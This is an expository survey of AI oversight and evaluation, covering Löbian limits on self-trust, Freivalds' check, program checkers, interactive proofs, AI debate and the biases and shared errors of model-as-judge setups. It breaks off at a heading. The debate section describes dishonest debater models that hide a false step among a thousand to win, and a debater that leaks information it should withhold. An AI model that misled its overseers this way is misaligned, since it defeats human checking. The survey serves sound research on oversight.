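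A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement that it is consistent. Likewise, a judge that passes everything would pass its own verdicts. So we can reasonably distrust self-certification without relying on a deep theorem.

By Kleene's second recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own description and compute with it, so self-reference does not rule out self-checking. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use this theorem to construct programs that simulate and modify themselves. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement. This rules out a procedure that works for every program, but a developer may still be able to settle the question for a particular one.

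Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change is beneficial. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with statistical estimates. Even the most sophisticated of them depend on external benchmarks and on criteria that people wrote.

### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem does cause trouble for an agent that insists on proof. Suppose an agent acts only after it has proved, in theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before doing so, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves that action safe. To finish the argument, it needs

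Prov(the action is safe) → the action is safe

and by Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The agent would have to examine every possible action in advance, and then it might as well not build the successor.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Löbian obstacle. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like a tile. An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker theory that its own theory can prove sound. But each successor must then give the next a still weaker theory, so a chain that starts with a hundred levels of trust runs out after a hundred rewrites.

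*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a different restriction, under which the successor may prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean allowing changes only to fixed parts of its code. According to the paper, the problem becomes much harder if the successor is allowed to act.

Weaker notions than proof can have the same problem. A standard logic of knowledge includes the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which is Prov(P) → P with "knows" in place of "proves". If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's argument applies and the axiom yields every sentence, true or false. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that four common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and offers two replacements that don't. Limits on memory and computing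 time do not remove the problem by themselves, since Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for agents with such limits.

Löb's theorem has a fairly narrow implication for evaluation loops, since it only keeps a judge from proving that a retrained version of itself will always be right on the grounds that both follow the same rules. A developer can still estimate how often the new judge is right by testing it on a few hundred labeled answers. Agents that weigh expected value instead of demanding proof face a milder problem. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note on a personal research site, analyses a theorem about such agents and finds that an error in the agent's knowledge of its future best choice adds to the error in the final guarantee without growing.

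Mahran describes a similar regress that involves no proofs. Certifying that a judge draws enough distinctions requires an evaluator that draws finer ones, and nobody has certified that evaluator. This is true but less serious than it sounds, because a check can be useful without drawing finer distinctions overall. In the example with twenty solutions, the judge sorts them into ten groups and an observer that reads only the reasoning sorts them into just two, but combining their groupings separates all twenty.

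### Checking a product without recomputing it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product with far less computation than calculating it takes. Suppose someone claims that the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, is C. Computing AB by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications. Freivalds' check picks a vector r, setting each entry to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and compares A(Br) with Cr without computing AB. This means multiplying a matrix by a vector three times, which takes n² multiplications each time. For n = 1,000, the check takes three million multiplications instead of a billion.

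Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 2], C = [4 4; 10 9]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The true product has an 8 in the bottom right corner, so C is wrong. With r = (0, 1), Br is (0, 2) and A(Br) is (4, 8), but Cr is (4, 9), and the check catches the error. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10) and the error survives. Of the four possible vectors, two catch it.

A correct C passes every trial, while a wrong C passes a single trial with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. A wrong C gives D some nonzero entry d, in row i and column j, and passes only if Dr is zero. Row i of Dr equals d × rⱼ plus terms that depend on the other entries of r. Once those other entries are chosen, the two equally likely values of rⱼ give results that differ by d, so at most one of them can be zero. Twenty independent trials lower the bound to 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and require sixty million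 multiplications.

This is a proved case of a generation-verification gap, but the size of the gap depends on the problem. *Maverick* (2026), which covers verifying language-model computations done by another machine, notes that the check saves nothing on the product of a matrix and a single vector, since checking that product takes as much work as computing it. Shortest-route problems use a different kind of matrix product, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of addition. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (Gasieniec, 2016) notes that this product seems much harder to verify. The proof above suggests why, since it subtracts C from AB, and no operation undoes taking a minimum.

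The check also needs coin tosses that the supplier of C could not predict. If the supplier knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column of C, and a thousand repetitions with the same r would not reveal any errors there. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) reports that refined versions need only about log n tosses, plus a constant, instead of n. But researchers had found no comparably fast method without randomness, and *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) describes reducing or removing the randomness as a key research goal.

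The specification, C = AB, also comes from outside. Freivalds' check does not test whether AB was the right product to compute.

### Programs that help check themselves

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, generalised the idea. Suppose a program is meant to compute a function, but nobody knows whether it is correct. A *program checker* takes the program and one input x, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts its answer on x with high probability. If the program's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability. A research grant summary on Grantome places checking between the older approaches of proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

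One well-known checker tests a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their nodes. Suppose the program answers that networks G and H are different. The checker picks G or H at random, hides the choice from the program, shuffles the chosen network's labels, and runs the program to compare the result with G. If G and H really are different, a correct program's answer always identifies the chosen network. If they are the same, their shuffled copies are indistinguishable, so the program's answer cannot depend on the choice and matches it only half the time. After twenty rounds, the probability that a wrong answer of "different" goes undetected is below one in a million.

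If the program instead answers that G and H are the same, the checker queries it further to match the nodes of G to those of H, one at a time. The checker then compares the connections itself. If they do not match, the program has made a mistake somewhere.

This is self-checking in a strong sense, because the program being checked does nearly all the computation. The test for different networks uses the principle behind Mahran's theorem, that an agent must respond identically to inputs it cannot tell apart. The checker arranges its questions so that a program that has answered wrongly must respond to inputs it cannot tell apart. This works only because the coin stays hidden from the program and "the same network" has an exact definition.

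A language model can give the same wrong answer to ten different wordings of a question, so asking it all ten is not guaranteed to expose the error, although the procedure looks similar.

### From interactive proofs to debate

An *interactive proof*, introduced in 1985, extends program checking to a prover that may be far more powerful than the checker and may try to deceive it. A weak verifier questions the prover about a claim. An honest prover can convince the verifier if the claim is true, but any prover will fail with high probability if it is false. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes.

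Some researchers have applied these proofs to machine learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) constructs protocols that check a learning algorithm's result without repeating the training, for certain classes of yes-or-no functions. Others have trained "self-proving" models that accompany each answer with a proof of its correctness. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people designed the verifier in that work by hand. A badly trained prover can fail to prove its right answers, but it should not be able to make the verifier accept wrong ones.

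All this assumes that the claim is about an exactly defined computation. A claim such as "this contract protects the tenant" depends instead on a person's judgment, which theorists represent as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that Shamir's result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method can work for all such computations. If the result depends on every one of 10,000 human judgments, the verifier has to check all 10,000.

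Debate tries to get around this by adding a second prover. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, and proved that it also reaches all of PSPACE and keeps working when the computation can consult an oracle. To see why an opponent helps, suppose one model claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in "yes" and another claims "no". Both state what the calculation looks like halfway through. If they agree on that, the disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise, it lies in the first. They keep halving the disputed stretch, and after twenty rounds only one step is left. The judge checks only that step.

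*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

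The judge must be right about that last small question. An average accuracy of 95% on small questions is not enough by itself, because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute toward the other 5%. Chen, Kalai and Xi also object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Irving and his co-authors had already acknowledged that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

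In a debate between AI models, a false claim is sometimes easier to defend than to refute. Suppose a dishonest model breaks a false claim into 1,000 technical steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may identify the conclusion as false without being able to find the bad step. If it has to pick a step at random, it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of choosing a sound one and losing the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that it arose spontaneously in earlier experiments on debate.

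The proposed remedy turns the opponent into an "estimator" that gives each step a probability of being true. The first model then has to pick a step and claim that its probability is too high or too low. If neither model can locate the flaw, the first model cannot reliably find a bad estimate, so it fails to win. The estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than the model it opposes.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9% instead of 100%, the conclusion's probability falls to 37%, assuming independent errors. The method therefore guarantees a win only for arguments that still hold after small changes of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these arguments stable. They consider stability a reasonable demand when the steps rest on imprecise human judgments, and they prefer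 rejecting a true claim to accepting a false one. An early version of the paper used a faulty definition of stability, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the second model by assuming a different kind of stability, in which the final result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments, say 1%, were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the judgments that the prover reports. If more than 1% of them are false, 500 random checks miss all the false ones less than 1% of the time. The difficult part of the proof shows that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. In the most efficient version, the number of checks depends on the tolerated fraction of errors and hardly on the total number of judgments.

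They argue that many tasks have this property or could acquire it if developers rephrased questions or asked several people. But their own example, a long legal contract, is a difficult case. If every passage has to be correct, one bad clause makes the whole contract fail, so false answers about that clause alone would change the result. The method is much better suited to checking whether at least 99% of the passages are sound than whether the contract is safe to sign.

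A debate that reaches the right verdict may still have side effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can follow the rules, stay honest, and still use the transcript to disclose information it should have withheld.

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs that debate makes verdicts on standard datasets more accurate. But the judge still has to be right on the small steps. If it makes the same mistake as a debater about the library version, narrowing the dispute to that question will not correct the error.

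## Why judges and generators make the same mistakes

The simplest case of a shared mistake is a model that grades its own answer. Suppose a model answers that a train that leaves at 9:40 and travels for 95 minutes arrives at 11:05, while another model correctly answers 11:15. When a developer asks the first model which answer is better, it may repeat its arithmetic error and pick 11:05. It has then chosen its own answer, but it would have picked 11:05 whichever model had written it.

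A model may favour text because the text is its own, in which case a developer can avoid the problem by using a judge from another company. It may also favour its own mistakes because whatever caused them also affects its grading, and then another judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In a third case, the model prefers its own answer because that answer is better. Much of the research on self-preference tries to tell these three cases apart.

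### Separating bias from quality

A raw gap between the marks a judge gives itself and the marks it gives others says little, because a good model ought to come out ahead. Wataoka and colleagues used people's votes as the standard instead. Their measure is

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

On pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 picked its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people had preferred it. Where people had preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed with them only 42.5% of the time. The difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

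It is hard to say how much of that is favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so any judge that leaned toward answers like GPT-4's would have agreed with them most of the time and scored high on this measure. A judge from another company might have leaned the same way, but the formula does not compare GPT-4 with such a judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, proposed the *DBG score*, which is the share of comparisons a judge awards to itself minus the share that a "gold" judge awards to it. They assume that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the answer's true lead in quality, b is the judge's bias toward itself, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), so

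DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

Subtracting the second term removes most, but not all, of the effect of quality. A bias of b = 0.5 produces a DBG score of 12 points when the two answers are equally good but only 2 points when δ = 3, because a judge that already picks its own answer 95% of the time can't pick it much more often.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B underrated its own outputs by about two points when it judged them against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgments gave it 54.5%. Without correcting against the gold judgments, Qwen would have appeared to favor itself slightly, because Llama gave it only 50.0%.

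Chen, Wang and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 models of several sizes against the same Llama model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion had 2.1. They conclude that larger models are fairer judges. But the smallest model's score may reflect an inability to judge rather than favouritism. A judge that chooses at random awards itself half of its comparisons, so if such a weak model wins 8% of them under the gold judgments, its DBG score would be 42 points without any favouritism.

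The gold judgments are also a proxy, since they combine the verdicts of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of Llama answers, the larger model got 66% of the wins under the gold judgments and 63% under human annotation. The two sets of judgments agreed on 74 of the 100 pairs, when about 54 would have matched by chance. This three-point gap in win rate is larger than the 14-billion-parameter model's DBG score of 2.1 points, so small DBG scores mean little, whether positive or negative.

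### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks with tests, which have true labels and so don't need gold judgments made by a model. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers then looked at the comparisons in which exactly one answer was right, and called a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

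When strong models chose their own answers, they were usually right. On the mathematics problems, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right in about 97% and 95% of those cases, respectively. But when Qwen2.5-72B's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions.

These figures are compatible because a strong model's own answer is usually right. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 950 of 1,000 such comparisons. It picks that answer in 940 of those 950, and in 43 of the 50 where it is wrong. Then 940 of its 983 votes for itself are correct, which is 96%, even though it fails to correct itself in 86% of the cases where it could have. A developer who uses the judge to rank models may hardly notice those 43 votes, but one who uses it to find the model's mistakes would catch only 7 of the 50.

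Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that better generators are better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. This is weaker evidence of judging skill than it seems. The correlation would appear even if every judge always voted for its own answer without reading the other one, because a better generator's answer is right more often.

None of this settles why Qwen picks its own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took a question on which the judge's answer had lost to a better one and replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from some other model. If the judge picks that stranger's answer just as readily, its vote for itself had nothing to do with authorship. In symbols, the measure is the average of

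P(judge picks its own losing answer) − P(judge picks another model's losing answer)

over the same questions, with the same better answer as the alternative each time.

They reran four earlier studies this way, including the two just described, on 37,448 pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the earlier methods, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On everyday prompts, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model picked its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, about what random choice would produce.

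In larger models, a real part of the effect remains after the control, which the average obscures. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 percentage points of that remained after the control. For Llama-3.3-70B, 23.3 of 65.4 points remained. These results come from only 50 and 58 questions, respectively, because strong models make few mistakes to study, but both remaining effects are well beyond chance.

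Another model's losing answer could also differ from the judge's in ways that matter, for instance by being less convincing. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones. Since the conclusions were identical, some of the remaining effect probably comes from how the answer is written.

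In all of the cases that make up the 89.6%, the judge still preferred the worse answer. The control attributes these errors to poor judgment rather than favouritism. That makes the problem harder to solve, because a judge that endorses anyone's wrong answer will do so for generators from other companies too.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favour their own wrong answers less often when they write out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. But when Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning against their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

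### Models that mark themselves down

Newer models differ in whether they favor their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of ten. They then showed each model its own answer paired with a rival's that had scored within a quarter of a point of it, and repeated the comparison with the order swapped. They counted how often the model picked its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

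LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked itself in 74.1% of its pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked itself in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed almost no bias. More capable models were not reliably less biased.

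As Yang and colleagues define it, the subtraction cannot cancel out a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, though they intend it to. Every pair of outsiders enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline is half the rate at which the judge sticks to its choice when the order changes. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points would beat rivals that write plain prose, and its baseline would still be at most 0.5. The measured bias therefore includes a preference for text of the same kind, regardless of its source. Claude's negative figure may mean only that it prefers a style other than its own.

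A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001 because it almost never made the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped, whether or not one of them was its own. And "equal quality" here means that two other models rated the answers as equal. When three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, their groupings matched the models' ratings of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time. The researchers had chosen these cases because they were difficult.

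Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a more uniform result with image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images and then scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale to adjust for strict and lenient marking, then measured how far each judge's score for each model's captions was above or below the other judges' scores. All twelve models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. InternVL2.5-8B had the largest deviation, at 3.02 standard deviations, where the maximum possible with twelve judges is about 3.3.

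Here the average judge serves as the standard, so a model that correctly rated its own captions higher than the other judges did would count as biased. That could explain one or two of the twelve, but hardly all of them. The tasks also differ, since a one-sentence caption leaves a judge less room to prefer a rival's structure or thoroughness than a long answer to an everyday prompt does. Together, the two results suggest that the direction of the bias depends on both the task and the model.

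### Recognition, familiarity and style

A model could favour its own text because it recognises that text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries was correlated with a preference for them. When Roytburg and colleagues included those summaries in their rerun, the preference reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less support than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Models may still recognise their own text, but these summaries no longer show a preference for that recognition to explain.

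A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested that a judge could favor its own answers without recognizing them. On this account, a judge evaluates an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two runs of the same model give more similar answers than two different models do, so a model tends to mark its own answers right. The same would happen if someone sat an exam and marked it a week later. The train example works the same way, and the explanation fits the finding that judges pick other models' wrong answers nearly as often as their own.

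Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model would have been likely to write the text itself. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity for that model because it produced them by drawing likely tokens.

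The researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Five of the six open models favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity answer, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six models, the judge's choices were similar in both groups when the difference in perplexity was the same, so they seemed to depend on familiarity rather than authorship.

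The evidence that judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar has gaps. OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to compute GPT-4's perplexity, so Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the largest bias. Another model, oasst-pythia-12b, strongly favoured familiar text but slightly undervalued its own answers, when the explanation predicts it would overvalue them. Familiar text may also differ from unfamiliar text in length, plainness or correctness, and sorting pairs by perplexity does not control for those differences.

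Changing the text itself gives stronger evidence. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in each pair in the same style. When that style was meant to be attractive, the DBG score, which measures bias, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Style therefore seems to account for more than half of the measured bias in these two models. The rewriting may also have reduced differences in quality, although the researchers report that it barely changed the content.

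Fine-tuning two different models on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. This may only be because the two models had come to write alike, leaving a judge with fewer differences to base a preference on. Both could still disfavour a third model that writes differently.

Shared training data can spread a judge's preferences to other companies' models. Developers often fine-tune a new model on text that an existing model wrote, because such text is cheap. The new model learns the older one's phrasing and some of its mistakes. If the older model then acts as judge, it grades text that closely resembles its own. Researchers call the judge's resulting favouritism toward the new model *preference leakage*.

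Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid leakage by testing models from families other than those of their gold judges. The precaution failed in at least one case. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and one of the three gold judges was DeepSeek-V3. The tested model awarded itself 53.8% of its comparisons, while the gold judges awarded it 49.0%. The difference of 4.8 points is its DBG score. If leakage raised the gold judges' figure, the true bias would be larger.

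In the captioning experiment, LLaVA-1.5 favoured captions by other LLaVA models. Koyama and colleagues tentatively attribute such mutual preferences to reused components and overlapping fine-tuning data. Familiarity can also come from the questions, as in Xu and colleagues' translation tests, where passages were easier to translate for the models that had written them.

### Errors shared across companies

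Using a judge from another company would solve much of this if companies' models made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

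On Helm, each question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would pick the same option a third of the time if they guessed among them. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, guessing would produce the same wrong answer 13% of the time, and the average pair gave it 42% of the time. One pair on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

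When two models choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict, the excess does not measure how much they have in common. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting, and two models can choose the same one for unrelated reasons, as students do. An error in the answer key has a similar effect, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way. The cause makes little difference to a developer choosing a judge, however, because the judge will miss the generator's mistake either way.

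Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with shared errors. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points to the match rate. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average ones. On HuggingFace, whose models are all open and often build on one another, accuracy mattered less than company or architecture. Sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6, while the same accuracy advantage added about 5. Using models from different companies therefore provides some independence, but it may provide rather little among strong commercial models.

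To see how shared errors distort scores, suppose a judge marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. Then

judged accuracy = share both get right + (share both get wrong × m)

where m is the rate at which they pick the same wrong option. Take a judge that is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model that is right on 60%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 48% and both wrong on 8%. With m at one third, the judge would put the model's accuracy at 51%, which is nine points too low. Now suppose the weaker model seldom knows what the judge does not, so that both are right on 55% and both wrong on 15%, and m is 0.6. The judge then puts the model at 64%, four points too high.

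Kim and colleagues used each company's best model as a judge that graded other models' answers against its own. The judges tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge like this can't give credit for a correct answer it didn't reach itself. It will therefore understate progress once the models it grades become more accurate than it is.

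Inflated scores might still rank models correctly. In the example with unrelated errors, the judge understates most scores, but a more accurate model always scores higher. The order can change only when some models share more of the judge's errors than others.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an AI judge ranked two models in the opposite order from their multiple-choice scores. Qwen2.5-72B, judging without an answer key, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

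To find out whether this was general, Goel and colleagues needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because both models are accurate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, *CAPA*, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

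Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would agree on the right option 49% of the time and on the same wrong option 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their agreement is 24 points above chance, out of a possible 48, so CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical ones. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% count as nearly alike even if their top choices differ.

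Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. Similar models are often more accurate too, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Accuracy also had a strong effect of its own, which was larger with better judges. Its coefficient was 0.51 with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and 1.04 with Qwen2.5-72B. Scores from capable judges therefore follow true accuracy when the models differ widely in accuracy, and similarity distorts comparisons most when the models are about equally accurate.

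Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of recruiters to favour candidates like themselves. A judge could produce the same correlation between similarity and score without preferring similar models, simply by checking answers against its own. They acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

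### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers often respond to doubts about one judge by using several and averaging their scores. Suppose n judges each give a score with a random error of variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

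The average of k independent judges would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine judges and a correlation r of 0.5, k is 9/5, or 1.8, close to the count in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. A tenth judge raises k only to 1.82, and no number of judges can raise it above 1/r, which is 2.

If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The 60% match rate that Kim and colleagues found measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both err. It does not belong in the formula as r, which here describes how often their errors coincide.

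The formula describes the spread of an average and assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on where the shared errors fall. Suppose nine judges are each 80% accurate. On 10% of items, something they have in common misleads all of them, and on the rest they err independently. By the formula, the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges. The majority vote removes nearly all the independent errors, so the panel is right on 90% of items, up from 80% for a single judge. Nine fully independent judges would have reached 98%, but in this example adding more judges cannot raise accuracy above 90%. The judges vote unanimously for the remaining mistakes, so there is no disagreement to warn of them.

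Panels of judges reduce self-preference more effectively than they reduce shared errors. If each judge in a panel of nine favours only its own answers, only one is biased toward any given generator, and averaging the scores cuts that bias to a ninth. Koyama and colleagues combined the captioning judges with weights fitted to the task, and the combination showed less bias toward particular models while still agreeing with people about as well. Even if favouritism disappears in a panel, the judges may still share other errors.

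The correlation between judges may be rising. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If the correlation r rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the most a panel of any size can be equivalent to falls from 2 independent judges to 1.4. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, because as models make fewer real mistakes, correct answers marked wrong make up a larger share of their recorded errors.

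Verdicts alone are not enough to calculate r or accuracy. Observed agreement can be calculated without labels, but the expected agreement in CAPA depends on how often each model is right, and measuring that requires items with true labels.

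## How far a few true labels can correct a biased judge

True labels often take an expert's time, so a developer might buy only a few hundred, measure how far off the judge is, and correct its cheap verdicts on everything else. This removes the bias. But Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the generator, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their tests, the reduction was often much smaller.

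### How better models can get lower scores

Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 80% of them right, and marks another model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own. Three newer models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and some that the judge gets wrong.

| True score | Right, and matches the judge | Wrong, and matches the judge | Judge's score |
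|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 15% | 95% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 5% | 85% |

The 20% of questions that the judge gets wrong have only two possible answers each, so the judge marks a correct answer wrong and gives the mark to any model that repeats its mistake. Each further improvement on these questions therefore lowers a model's score, and the models are ranked in exactly the reverse order.

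With four options the effect is weaker. When the judge is wrong, a model may correct an answer that already differed from the judge's, which leaves its judged score unchanged. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU. GPT-4, which got 84% of the questions right, graded Claude Sonnet and a series of imaginary models made by turning some of Claude's wrong answers into right ones. Llama-3-70B, which got 79% right, graded the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. The judges' labels badly distorted both rankings, though Llama's did not fully reverse the order of the real models.

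How a judge's mistakes are distributed matters more than how many it makes. In another of their tests, a simulated judge gave the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. The ranking barely changed, because random mistakes aren't concentrated on the better models.

A judge's agreement rate alone guarantees very little about a ranking. An 85% agreement rate allows up to 15 points of bias in either direction, so the order is certain only for models whose true scores are more than 30 points apart. Leading models often differ by a point or two, so ranking them with the same certainty would take an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

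### Correcting the score with a labeled sample

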